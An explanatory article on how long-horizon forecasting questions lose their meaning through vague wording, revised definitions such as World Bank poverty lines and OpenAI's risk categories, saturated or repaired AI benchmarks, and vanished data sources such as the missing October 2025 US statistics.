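# How multi-year forecasting questions lose their meaning before they resolve

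## What does a forecasting question fix in advance, and what can change before it resolves?

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, written so that people can answer it now with a probability and someone can check the answers later. Websites, intelligence agencies and betting markets use such questions to collect estimates about elections, epidemics, wars and new technologies, and to find out which forecasters to trust. Many run for weeks or months, but some run for decades. In that time an agency may close, the method for calculating a statistic may change, and a common word may change meaning, while the text of the question stays the same.

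### The parts of a question

*Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for entries to a yearly contest, shows beginners how to write a question about how well the US Congress is doing. "Will Congress do a good job?" is no use, because two people can watch the same Congress and disagree. Asking whether its approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026 is much better, and specifying whose approval figure counts improves the question further.

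That one line is the title. Below it are the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide which answer counts as correct. They name a resolution source, here the pollster whose number determines the answer. The contest's co-host, Metaculus, is an online platform that collects probability forecasts from the public and scores thousands of forecasters. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise question writers to move long definitions into fine print and to consider a fallback clause, which says what happens if, for example, the pollster stops publishing. Most questions also have a background section, but it isn't binding, and the criteria take precedence if the two conflict.

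Each question has an open date, when forecasting starts, and a closing date, when it stops. The resolution date is when the question's author expects the answer to be known, but Metaculus warns that this date is often a guess and is not binding. The binding deadline is the one in the question's text, such as "before January 1, 2040". A forecast's horizon is the time from the day someone makes it to the day the question resolves.

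At the end, somebody has to look up the figure and announce the result, which is called the resolution. The person, panel, vote or program that decides it is the resolver. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve public questions. They also strongly discourage changing a question after its open date, because people have already made forecasts based on the old text. The wording is therefore fairly unlikely to change, but nothing comparable prevents changes to the pollster, its sampling method or the public's idea of "approval".

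### Why a score needs a settled outcome

Forecasters compete on accuracy, so the scoring formula has to reward them for stating what they believe. A proper scoring rule does this by giving forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. The usual example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and says so, she scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she said 90% to look bold, her expected score would be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, someone who believes *p* and states *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest only when *q* equals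 *p*.

The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed under this rule in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The tournament used the original version of the score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", doubling the numbers above. Kokotajlo (2019) calculates in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that someone who always said 80% and was right 80% of the time would have scored 0.32, about the middle of the field.

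The scoring formula has one branch for yes and one for no. If nobody can establish which applies, the forecast gets no score. The resolver may also announce a clear outcome that doesn't match the event the forecaster had in mind. Because the formula uses the announced outcome, it rewards a good probability for the event only as long as the two agree, and a long horizon gives them time to diverge.

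### The clairvoyance test and its limits

Question writers have a standard check for loose wording, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard called the clarity test and forecasters mostly know as Tetlock's clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who can see every future fact, but will not guess at what the author meant, could say whether the criteria came true. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" also fails, because states now seldom declare war and prefer to speak of police actions or special military operations. Metaculus suggests replacing the big question with several narrow ones, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

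That replacement question has two different problems. The first is that it doesn't specify which measure of GDP to use. The IMF publishes GDP both at market exchange rates and adjusted for what money buys in each country, and by the adjusted measure China overtook the United States in the 2010s. This ambiguity was there from the start, and a reader can find it today using only the text and the current tables. The second problem is that the question depends on the IMF existing in 2049, on its still ranking countries, and on GDP still being a fair sign of national power. If any of these stops being true, the question will have drifted even though its text was fine when written. Question drift is a change in a question's effective meaning caused by changes in the world while its text stays the same.

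One Metaculus question was out of date on the day it opened. It was about whether Facebook would, before 2026, introduce a feature explaining why users see what they see in their news feeds. Facebook had already done so, and the question's author did not know.

Problems with real questions often come from both loose wording and later events. In 2016, two members of the effective altruism community bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. "Regularly", "restaurant" and "sells" were loose from the start, but this did little harm until a company opened a test kitchen that served cultured meat for free. The bettors needed an arbiter, and according to Juan Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021), even the arbiter was not sure afterwards that the ruling was correct.

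A question that passes the clairvoyance test today may not pass in ten years. One reason is that the people who apply the test aren't clairvoyant. A real clairvoyant would notice that the IMF was going to stop its rankings. Question writers can only check the futures they think of, so a pass means that the criteria give an answer in those futures. Metaculus concedes in its FAQ that criteria would have to cover every possible outcome to rule out failure altogether, and that this gets harder the further away the resolution date is.

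The other reason is that a question can keep passing the test after it stops being worth asking, because the test checks whether an answer will exist, not whether it will still mean what it would have meant at the start. Suppose a forecaster in 1910, three years after a Hague convention obliged states to declare war before fighting, had asked whether one great power would declare war on another by 1960. A clairvoyant could answer that question at any point. But by the 1950s large armies were fighting in Korea with no declaration between the main parties, and a clear "no" on a question like this would have told readers very little about war.

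Questions on some subjects keep their meaning until they resolve. *Long range subjective probability* scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from experts in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and about which countries would have nuclear weapons. The last of these questions became resolvable only in 2022. The researchers had picked variables that seldom change, and in 2022 people could still tell whether a border had moved.

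### Ambiguous and Annulled

When a question fails, Metaculus can close it without a yes or a no in two ways. It resolves the question as Ambiguous when it is unclear what happened, because reports conflict or the available material doesn't cover it. It annuls the question when the facts are clear but the question's text was flawed or its assumptions didn't hold. Forecasters get no score in either case. Before April 2023, Metaculus recorded both kinds of failure as Ambiguous, so older records don't separate unclear events from flawed questions.

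Two of the FAQ's three main grounds for annulment are underspecified questions and subverted assumptions. A question is underspecified when something happens that its criteria don't cover. An assumption is subverted when the author expected, usually without writing it down, that a data source would keep its method or that an organisation would report on an event, and this turns out to be wrong. Most question drift would fall under subverted assumptions.

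The third ground is imbalanced outcomes. An example is a question on whether some government is hiding a stock of smallpox virus. A leak could prove that it is, but hardly anything could prove that it isn't, so in practice the question can only resolve Yes or be annulled. A forecaster who says 99% therefore risks nothing, because they get an excellent score if the leak comes and no score if it doesn't. Even though the scoring formula is proper, forecasters no longer do best by reporting their true probability, because the question is scored only if the answer is Yes.

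The line between an Ambiguous resolution and an annulment is less clear than the definitions suggest. Metaculus lists a vanished data source among the reasons for an Ambiguous resolution, and an organisation's unexpected silence among the failed assumptions that lead to annulment. The same event could fit both descriptions. Metaculus also annuls some questions as a matter of routine. It lets people forecast one event on the condition that another does or doesn't happen, and it annuls the version whose condition wasn't met. Anyone counting annulled questions as failures has to exclude these first.

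Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract between the platform and everyone who chooses to forecast. If two careful readers interpret the criteria in different but equally reasonable ways, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the average of their forecasts will combine answers to different questions. The platform therefore follows the written text whenever it can.

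### Letter and intent

Following the text also has drawbacks, and Gil's terms are the most useful for describing them. An *ambiguous* question leaves room for competing readings. A *misaligned* question may be perfectly clear, but what its criteria literally say no longer matches what the asker wanted to learn. Gil expects both faults to get worse with time. For example, a question becomes ambiguous if a news outlet named in its criteria folds, and misaligned but still resolvable if the outlet survives under new leadership with a new focus.

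Gil's example of misalignment is a contract on Tradesports, an early betting exchange, about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that a missile had left North Korean airspace. The department treated such details as secret, so the exchange settled the contract as "no". The traders seem to have thought only about whether a launch would happen and overlooked the confirmation rule. They lost money, but the price gave readers a decent estimate of the chance of a launch, which was what they cared about. Gil points out that the result would have been reversed if traders had accounted for the rule. A trader who saw an 80% chance of a launch and a 50% chance that the Pentagon would confirm it should have paid 40 cents on the dollar, and a reader who took that price as the chance of a launch would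 have been badly misled.

The Good Judgment Project had the same problem in its first months. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues) lists the tournament's questions with their dates. Question 1007, opened on 1 September 2011, was whether there would be a "lethal confrontation involving government forces" in the South or East China Sea before the end of the year. The underlying concern was Chinese aggression towards neighbouring states. The question closed on 11 December, three weeks early. A Chinese fishing captain stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death on 12 December Korean time, part of which was still 11 December in America. The list doesn't say why the question closed, but the dates fit, and forecasters who retell the case say the stabbing settled it.

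This roughly meets the question's wording, since the man who died belonged to a government force. The location is doubtful because Associated Press (2011) put the fight in the Yellow Sea, which would have to count as the northern part of the East China Sea. But the death was very little evidence of Chinese aggression. The officers had boarded the boat on suspicion of illegal fishing in waters rich in crab, and an analyst told the AP that relations between the two countries would hardly suffer. The question already had this flaw when it opened, and a suspicious reader could have noticed it then, because another South Korean officer had died in a fight with Chinese fishermen in 2008.

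The question writers responded in the next version, in January 2012, by specifying a "significant" lethal confrontation, with an asterisk on the word. By 2015, Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation in the South or East China* (2015) required at least three deaths and the involvement of military or law enforcement personnel on both sides, which would have excluded the fishing captain's case on both counts. A later question about China and the Philippines, Good Judgment Open's *When will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces*, lowered the number to two and added a rule for crews that mix official forces with supposed civilians. These changes are sensible, but each one alters which incidents count. Under the 2015 wording, a Chinese warship deliberately shooting one foreign sailor would not have counted, though it would be much stronger evidence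 of Beijing's intentions than a fight over crabs.

Tetlock thinks that some of this is unavoidable. In *Edge Master Class 2015* he described a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that pass the clairvoyance test tend to be about small things and policymakers care about large ones. His example was a naval clash in the South China Sea, which on its own would reveal "perhaps not that much" about what China wants. He proposed approaching the large question through a cluster of narrow ones, on fishing rights, drone sales, defence spending and contested islands. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that a string of separate incidents need not add up to an aggressive country. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that a cluster shifts the debate towards one side or the other. Clusters also help over a long horizon, because if one question loses its meaning the others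 can keep theirs, provided that they don't all depend on the same source or definition.

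## What happens when a definition or a method of measurement changes?

In some fields, nearly every forecasting question depends on the same definition. Most questions about global extreme poverty, for example, rely on the World Bank's international poverty line, which the Bank has changed twice since the start of 2022. Such revisions are ordinary in official statistics because measurement methods keep improving. An institution can also change its reporting categories, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with its scale of dangerous AI capabilities. In other cases the definition stays the same, but the thing it describes changes so much that the old measure no longer tracks it.

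### How a poverty count moves

The World Bank's count of people in extreme poverty combines estimates of the world's income distribution and of the poverty line. Its statisticians build the distribution from household surveys, converting local currencies into "international dollars" using purchasing power parities (PPPs), exchange rates that allow for what money buys in each country. They set the line at the median of the national poverty lines of low-income countries. New price data, a new survey or a government's decision to raise its own poverty line can each change the count, even for years long past. The line began at $1 a day in 1985 prices and, after several updates listed by the World Bank, stood at $1.90 in 2011 prices.

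In autumn 2022 the World Bank replaced its $1.90 poverty line with one of $2.15 in 2017 prices. Although the line was higher, the number of people counted as poor in 2017 fell by 15 million, according to the Bank's *How do the 2017 PPPs change our understanding of global and regional*. The new price data showed that money went slightly further in some poor countries than the old data had suggested, which more than offset the increase.

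The next revision was much larger. In its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the World Bank raised the line to $3.00 in 2021 prices, and the count for 2022 went from 713 million to 838 million. Our World in Data's explainer *$3 a day* (2025) breaks down the increase in the line. US prices rose by 11% between 2017 and 2021, which on its own would have taken the line to $2.38. New price comparisons between countries would have brought it to $2.46. Most of the remaining rise came from low-income countries that had raised their own lines, largely because more detailed surveys had recorded consumption that the old ones missed. Mali's line went from $1.95 to $3.41 and Burkina Faso's from $2.16 to $3.04. Burkina Faso's line was the median of the 23 countries in the calculation, so the Bank rounded it to $3.00 and applied it worldwide.

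A change in India's survey had the opposite effect. Older surveys covered everything people had consumed in the past 30 days. The new one uses the past week for perishable goods and the past year for a few rare purchases, which helps people remember more. Recorded consumption rose, and the World Bank revised its 2022 count of poor people down by 45 million in South Asia and up by 111 million in sub-Saharan Africa.

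Our World in Data gives three counts for 2024 alone, and the World Bank (2026) has since revised the last of them twice.

| Poverty line | Edition of the data | People in extreme poverty in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.15 in 2017 prices | Before June 2025 | 692 million |
| $2.38 in 2021 prices (the old line plus inflation) | June 2025 | About 540 million |
| $3.00 in 2021 prices | June 2025 | 817 million |
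| $3.00 in 2021 prices | September 2025 | 839 million |
| $3.00 in 2021 prices | March 2026 | 847 million |

Suppose someone had asked in 2023 whether fewer than 700 million people would be in extreme poverty in 2024, according to the World Bank. The Bank's estimate would have resolved the question Yes in May 2025 and No in July, although the world had not become poorer in between. In the new data, the income threshold for the world's poorest tenth was 16% higher, after inflation, than in the old data. A resolver who used the new data but kept the old poverty line's purchasing power would also have said Yes, by a wide margin. Naming the World Bank as the source doesn't settle the answer, because the Bank still publishes estimates in 2017 prices alongside its new headline figures.

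Fixing the line would have removed most, but not all, of this difference. The last three rows use the same line, but the count still rose by 30 million in nine months as new surveys came in. The Bank also expects another round of price data in 2027, so the line could well move again before the questions about 2030 resolve.

### Which poverty questions survive

Real questions vary a lot in how vulnerable they are to these revisions. Metaculus' *What will be the percentage of the world population in $1.90-a-day* (2020) concerns poverty in 2030 and is scheduled to resolve in 2033. It specifies 2011 prices as well as the $1.90 line, so it has one answer even though the World Bank stopped using $1.90 as its main poverty line two years after the question opened.

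That answer may still be hard to find. The Bank lets users of its data platform set their own poverty line, and in June 2025 it promised to keep the estimates in 2017 prices available, but this question needs 2011 prices. No single exchange rate converts one edition's dollars into another's, because each new price survey changes how countries compare. In the switch from 2017 to 2021 dollars, the same incomes rose by 21% on average in low-income countries and by 11% in high-income ones. A resolver who had to convert $1.90 would need to choose a method, and different methods might give slightly different percentages.

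A careless resolver could do much worse than that by using the Bank's headline figure. The Metaculus community's median forecast was 6.0%, with a middle range of 4.4% to 7.2%. The Bank now projects that 9% of the world will be in extreme poverty in 2030 under its current poverty line. Resolving the question with that figure would put the outcome well outside the range, and forecasters who had understood the question perfectly would get bad scores.

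A question with a higher threshold has a similar problem. Metaculus' *How many people in the world will live on $10* also uses 2011 prices. It is part of *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a tournament launched in 2022 on 30 measures of human progress, with separate questions on each measure for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. For 2025, the community's middle range was 4.57 to 4.69 billion people, a width of only 120 million. The June 2025 update added 258 million people to the 2022 count below the highest of the Bank's three global lines, 95 million of them because of new surveys, mostly India's. That line is $8.30 in 2021 prices, so the revision is only a rough guide to what happened at $10 in 2011 prices. Still, new surveys alone could move the outcome by most of the width of the community's range, even for a forecaster who was right about the world economy.

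The tournament's usual criteria use the earliest credible figure that Our World in Data reports and exclude later revisions. This rule settles which edition of the data counts, but not how to convert that edition's dollars into 2011 dollars, and it makes the result depend on when statisticians publish. The organisers had warned that the poverty question would probably miss the prize deadlines. The World Bank's update of 5 June 2025 included enough surveys to report a world figure for 2023, but it came five weeks after the cutoff for the 2023 prizes.

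Metaculus' *Fewer than 375M in extreme poverty by 2030?* is more exposed to a change of definition, because its title gives a number of people but no poverty line. Forecasters put the chance at 15%. If "extreme poverty" keeps the purchasing power of the old $2.15 line, the number of poor people has to fall by 31%, from about 540 million in 2024 to 375 million. If it means whatever line the World Bank currently uses, the number has to fall by 56%, from 847 million. An average of forecasts from people who read the title differently wouldn't be a good answer to either question.

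Other questions can still be resolved almost as intended. Metaculus' *What will the global median income or consumption per day be* (2024) opened seven months before the Bank changed its units, and specifies 2017 dollars. Our World in Data found that the median for 2024 was $8.25 in the old units and $9.20 in the new ones. Dividing $9.20 by 1.11 to remove inflation gives $8.29, so a resolver who notices the change of units gets nearly the same answer from both editions.

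Comparing two years also helps. Metaculus' *Will the number of people in extreme poverty in 2020 be lower*, which compares 2020 with 2015, resolved Yes. The Bank says that new price data and poverty lines usually shift a whole series up or down together, so a comparison tends to stay valid if both numbers come from the same edition. A revision can still change the answer when the question depends on the size of the change. The June 2025 revision raised the poverty rate for 1990 by 6 percentage points and the rate for 2022 by only 1.5, which increased the estimated number of people who had escaped extreme poverty between those years from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion. The answer to a question about whether that number would exceed 1.4 billion would have changed from No to Yes.

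### OpenAI redraws its risk categories

The World Bank kept publishing a figure called extreme poverty. But after OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a new AI model needs, its scorecard no longer included some of the things forecasters had been predicting.

The earlier version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN). OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each. While this version was in force, the website AI Digest ran a survey of forecasts for 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. In four of the questions, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would report scores above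 a given threshold by the end of 2025. The threshold was Medium for cybersecurity and autonomy and High for CBRN and persuasion, and it applied to a model's score before OpenAI added safeguards.

On 15 April 2025, less than a third of the way through the year, OpenAI changed the scale it used to rate AI risks. The three tracked categories in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company had stopped distinguishing Low from Medium and would only decide whether a risk had reached High or Critical. Persuasion, on which recent models had already reached Medium, was no longer a category. OpenAI said it would handle it through its usage rules and its investigations of misuse.

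*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* says the survey's organisers planned to resolve two of the four questions as Ambiguous. The other two, on cybersecurity and autonomy, had already resolved Yes because two OpenAI systems, Deep Research and o3-mini, had reached Medium on them before the change.

So the original text led to one answer for cybersecurity and autonomy, but only because of timing. If no model had reached Medium on cybersecurity by April, OpenAI would have had no reason to report a Medium score after that. A High score would still have counted as "Medium or higher", so the question would have stayed open with a harder threshold. The answer might have remained uncertain until the last weeks of the year, when, according to Axios, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High on cybersecurity.

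By the summer of 2025, the CBRN question had two defensible answers. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with a High rating for biological and chemical threats, having warned about the risk of bioweapons the month before. Those threats are half of CBRN, and one can argue that a model that is highly dangerous in biology is highly dangerous in any category that includes biology, which would make the answer Yes. But OpenAI never scored the model on CBRN, and a High on the new scale may not mean what it meant on the old one. Anyone who insists on the question's original category would answer No or decline to answer. In July 2026, Metaculus' copy of the question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, still showed a forecast of 10% and had not been resolved.

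Read literally, the persuasion question is whether OpenAI would *report* a score of High or above by 31 December 2025, so it can be answered even though the score no longer exists. If OpenAI had stopped scoring persuasion and had reported no such score before April, the answer is clearly No. Tradesports reasoned this way when it settled its contract on the unconfirmed North Korean missile launch as "no". AI Digest's organisers chose the opposite policy for a very similar problem.

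Both policies are defensible. A literal No follows the wording, and a forecaster could have allowed for the chance that OpenAI would drop the category. But most people who answered in December 2024 were presumably thinking about how persuasive AI models would become, and a No would reward them for an editorial decision at OpenAI. A No would also give later readers the impression that somebody had tested the models and found them below the threshold. On Metaculus the natural outcome would be annulment, because the question was written on the assumption that OpenAI would keep scoring persuasion.

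Closing such questions without a score can also reward overconfident forecasts of Yes. A question about whether something will reach a threshold by December can resolve Yes as early as February, but can resolve No only in December. If somebody redraws the categories in April, the early Yes answers have already been scored, and any question that was heading for No is void. Someone who had said 90% to all four questions would have had an excellent Brier score of 0.01 on each of the two that resolved in time, and no penalty for overconfidence on the other two. The smallpox question created a similar incentive, but here nobody could have found it by reading the text.

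### When the old measure stops tracking the thing

Some definitions become outdated without being revised, because the world changes. This happens unusually fast with AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored by the percentage that a system completes. AI Digest's survey included several questions about benchmarks, and Metaculus hosted versions of them. Two of these were about the best performance by the end of 2025 on OSWorld, which tests whether AI systems can operate ordinary computer software, and on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

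Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way to track a view of the future in which AI systems take over AI research and their capabilities surge. A benchmark score is useful evidence about that future only while the benchmark has hard tasks left. On one hacking exercise that Axios mentions, OpenAI's models went from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The scale has no room for another gain that large, and once models score near 100%, the exercise would be almost useless for judging which of two models was better at hacking. A forecasting question about the exercise would still resolve to a single answer, but few people would have any use for it.

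The last unsolved tasks in a benchmark also tend to include broken ones, because even a capable model fails a task whose automatic check rejects correct work. This gives the maintainers a reason to repair the benchmark, so a change in ability can lead to a change in the method of measurement. OSWorld's maintainers released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025, halfway through the period that the survey question covered. The question's title mentions only OSWorld, so a resolver could use the record for either version.

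Scores from before and after a benchmark repair are not comparable. Suppose ten of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible because their checks are faulty. A system that can do nine tenths of the sound tasks scores 81%. If the maintainers repair those ten and the system completes nine of them, its score rises to 90% although its ability hasn't changed. A repair can also lower scores, for instance by closing a loophole that let systems pass without doing the work. The only way to connect old and new results is to run the same systems on both versions, and a correction worked out for one system may not hold for another that fails on different tasks.

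Questions about the best score on a benchmark also depend on which version developers run. Once developers switch to a corrected version, few have a reason to keep running the old one, so its record stops rising even if systems continue to improve. A resolver who sticks to the original version would then report a score that reflects when developers stopped running it. If the maintainers withdraw a benchmark without replacing it, the question is in the same position as one whose source has closed.

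Over a century, the same thing can happen to measures that look much more stable. One of the Our World in Data questions is about the speed of the fastest supercomputer in 2122. Some of the tournament's professional forecasters pointed out that by then there may be no separate machines to rank, because people might assemble many small computing devices for one calculation and take them apart afterwards. The question would then have no answer, or its answer would depend on what counts as one computer. Another forecaster wondered what would qualify as sequencing a whole human genome, now that AI methods can fill in missing data and older standards of thoroughness may no longer be necessary. Forecasters also noted that automation could make goods so cheap that measured GDP would understate how much people's lives had improved.

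The organisers did foresee one change of this kind, and wrote a definition for it. For the tournament, humans are members of a species close enough to the people of 2022 to have children with them, using only medical help that could have been available in 1900. If the number of such humans falls below 5% of its earlier peak, humanity counts as extinct, and Metaculus would resolve all the questions as Ambiguous except those on population and economic growth. A resolver in 2122 should have little trouble applying this definition, but hardly anyone alive would accept the result if most people had by then altered their genes heavily or lived as software. The organisers knew this, and conceded that a future of human minds in machines might be a good one. They left such minds out of the definition to keep the questions simple, so the tournament would count humanity as extinct even if that world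 were populous and flourishing.

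## What happens when the source that was to settle the question disappears?

After a revision, a resolver still has a published figure. Sometimes there is no published figure, because the publisher has closed, the institution has dropped the series, nobody collected the data, or whoever holds the data no longer releases them. How much anyone can repair afterwards depends on which of these happened.

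When a publisher closes, its old figures usually survive in archives, so questions about past dates can still resolve. For later dates, someone else has to compile the figures, which is possible if the facts still appear elsewhere, as sports results do in newspapers. Replacing a source is harder when it produced the facts itself, as the Loebner Prize did. A well-known Metaculus question used this chatbot contest, which no longer runs, as a benchmark.

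An institution that discontinues a series often keeps collecting the raw data. The World Bank stopped using its $1.90 poverty line as a headline measure, but it still gathers the household surveys needed to estimate poverty at that line. LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, was calculated from banks' reports of their own borrowing costs, so no one could keep calculating it that way once the banks stopped reporting.

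Even a single missed data point is often lost permanently, because an agency can fill the gap later only if somebody kept a record at the time. For example, an employer can look up how many people it paid last October, but a household may not remember who was looking for work in a particular week.

Unpublished data can become available at any time if the holder agrees to release them. The Pentagon, for example, may well have known whether the North Korean missile in the Tradesports contract had left the country's airspace. But a late release doesn't always help. Metaculus corrects resolutions that were wrong given the information available at the time, which wouldn't obviously cover a document that a government declassified five years later.

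### Precise forecasts that were hard to check

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019), a researcher at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. He concluded that he could learn little from old forecasts. Many were too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were clear, but there was no good data to check them against. He warns that missing data is a particular danger over long horizons, because an agency that measures something reliably today may have stopped by the time the forecast comes due.

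His two examples come from a follow-up study he commissioned, for which Open Philanthropy wanted at least 400 usable forecasts. One forecast, made in 1967, was that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The evaluators found two sources whose figures differed substantially, and one source counted only people aged 15 and over. There were roughly four million 14-year-olds, a little under 2% of the forecast number, so the choice of source could affect whether the forecast was judged to be close. A census table by single year of age would let evaluators add the missing 14-year-olds, but it wouldn't resolve the rest of the difference.

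The other forecast, from 1980, was that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000. "City" is ambiguous, since a municipality can be much smaller than the urban area around it. The evaluators also had to guess the number for 2000 from the trend, because their two sources only had figures for other years. Countries hold censuses in different years, so a world count for any one year will always be partly an estimate.

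In both cases, the evaluators were looking for data that nobody had promised to keep, not for a named source that had vanished. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies had ever checked their forecasts, and many of the studies seem to have had no plan to do so. We can't tell from two examples how often this happens, but they show that a clear forecast about something as well documented as the US population can still leave evaluators guessing.

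### October 2025

The US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not approved its funding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the country's inflation and unemployment figures, suspended most of its work. It had already collected September's prices, and it recalled some staff to publish them nine days late, but it did not carry out its October price survey.

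Employers had kept their records, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics could collect October's payroll figures later and publish them with November's. But it never conducted October's household survey, the source of the unemployment rate, and it announced that it would not collect those data retroactively. Erika McEntarfer, the former bureau head whom President Trump had fired that summer after a disappointing jobs report, wrote that there was "no conspiracy", explaining that the survey can't be done in retrospect (Fortune, 2025).

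The October 2025 consumer price index was partly recoverable. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the agency obtained most of October's non-survey data but judged that collecting the survey prices retroactively would be costly and possibly inaccurate. Its software normally fills gaps using similar items priced in the same month. October had none, so the BLS reused the last known prices. These were from September for goods and services and from April for rents, because the BLS visits each group of homes every six months. It used these values to calculate November's index but didn't publish them, and most of its tables show a dash for October.

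The gap also affected other months. The November report, quoted in *BLS* (Calculated Risk, 2025), put inflation at 0.2% over two months and 2.7% over twelve. It gave no overall figure for November alone because there was no October index to compare it with. The BLS calculated the 2025 average from eleven months. Because the BLS had recorded no rise in surveyed rents for October, annual inflation was probably a little too low until it visited the same homes again in April 2026. A question about annual inflation in December 2025 would have resolved without trouble, but to a number that included this error.

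### Four answers for one missing month

The US Treasury needed a consumer price index for October because it sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Its rules already contained a formula for a missing month, which in effect raises the previous month's index by the average monthly increase over the past year. The department's announcement, *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities*, set the October index at 325.604, and the Treasury will keep that number even if the BLS later publishes its own. Tipswatch (2025), a site for buyers of these bonds, calculated that this meant a monthly rise of 0.25% and an annual inflation rate of 3.1%, up from 3.0% in September.

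Polymarket, where people bet on events with cryptocurrency, had a market on annual inflation to October that was to resolve according to the BLS report for that month. It had no fallback clause. Trades listed by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, include many at 99.9 cents on the dollar for 3.0%, which was September's rate. Traders were apparently almost certain that this rate would be used in place of October's.

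Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, had a formula for replacing a missing inflation figure. The formula in *YOYCPI*, the terms of its annual inflation contract, divides the last available price index by the index from 12 months earlier and raises the result to the power 13/12. This looks like a mistake, because it turns 12 months of price rises into 13. If annual inflation is a steady 3.0%, the formula gives about 3.3%.

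| How the October 2025 gap is filled | Annual inflation to October |
|---|---|
| Keep September's price index unchanged | About 2.9% |
| Reuse September's annual rate | 3.0% |
| Use the Treasury's index number | 3.1% |
| Apply Kalshi's formula to September's rate | About 3.3% |

The differences are small for an economist, but these markets pay out on tenths of a percentage point. A bet on exactly 3.0% would win under only one of these four rules.

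Kalshi had also tried to prepare for shutdowns. In its *CFTC Regulation 40.6 Amendment* (2023), it told its regulator that contracts would settle as "No" if no data arrived in time, so it was extending their expiry until the data came out or six months after the shutdown ended, whichever was sooner. Some members objected that the terms of contracts such as the one on monthly inflation explicitly promised a "No" in that case. They had a point, since a trader could have bought "No" partly as a bet on a shutdown. Kalshi answered that its rulebook allowed the change and that shutdowns were unrelated to the subject of these contracts.

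The six-month extension works well for late data. It would easily have covered September's figure, but October's would never have arrived. A year later, Robinhood's *CPI in October*, a contract on inflation in October 2026, still had the same rule.

Polymarket's market on monthly inflation in November had a more careful fallback. In the copy on Struct, if the BLS failed to release "the relevant figures" by the time of the next report, the market would use the most recent earlier month with data. This clause was probably meant for a late report, but the November report came out on 18 December without a figure for November alone. Read literally, the clause would use September's increase of 0.3%, while splitting the published two-month increase evenly would give 0.1% for November.

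The writers anticipated this problem for a market on November's jobs figures. Struct shows their note that the market would use the total for both months if the BLS combined October and November without clearly separating them. The rule works, but it changes the question to one about two months of hiring. The writers could add it only because they already knew which month's data was at risk.

### The end of Papers with Code

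Papers with Code was a website that listed the best published results on AI benchmarks, with links to the papers and software. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) compares it to Wikipedia because volunteers could edit it. Meta, which had acquired the site, closed it in 2025. The data survive, and according to Coursera, an open licence lets anyone copy and build on them.

So a resolver can still look up a record from 2023. Records set after the closure are harder to find because somebody has to keep reading new papers, and several projects now offer to do it. Papers With Code 2 used the archive to build a site with 40,176 benchmarks. nielz_r, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, started another, explaining in the June 2026 post *Reviving Papers with Code* that the original was no longer maintained. The engineer uses AI agents to extract results and checks them personally, but had covered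 only prominent papers at the time of the post.

Losing a source is a problem for questions about obscure benchmarks. Whatever source the criteria name, somebody has to find the best result in the literature, and Papers with Code used to do much of that work. Two Metaculus questions are due in December 2026. *What will be the state-of-the-art language modelling performance* (2020) drew 103 forecasters and has its last resolution on 13 December. It asks about WikiText-103, a benchmark scored by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *What will the state-of-the-art performance on one-shot image classification* is due a day later. It asks about miniImageNet, a test in which a system learns to recognise a kind of object from one example, and its 35 forecasters had a median of 91%.

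Its successors can report a record that is too low or too high. A site that misses papers will understate the record, and the frozen archive misses everything after the closure. A site that collects results automatically may misread a number and list it as the record, so taking the highest score on any of the sites isn't safe either. The miniImageNet question also requires that the model was not trained on extra data, so a site that doesn't show whether extra data was used can't settle the question.

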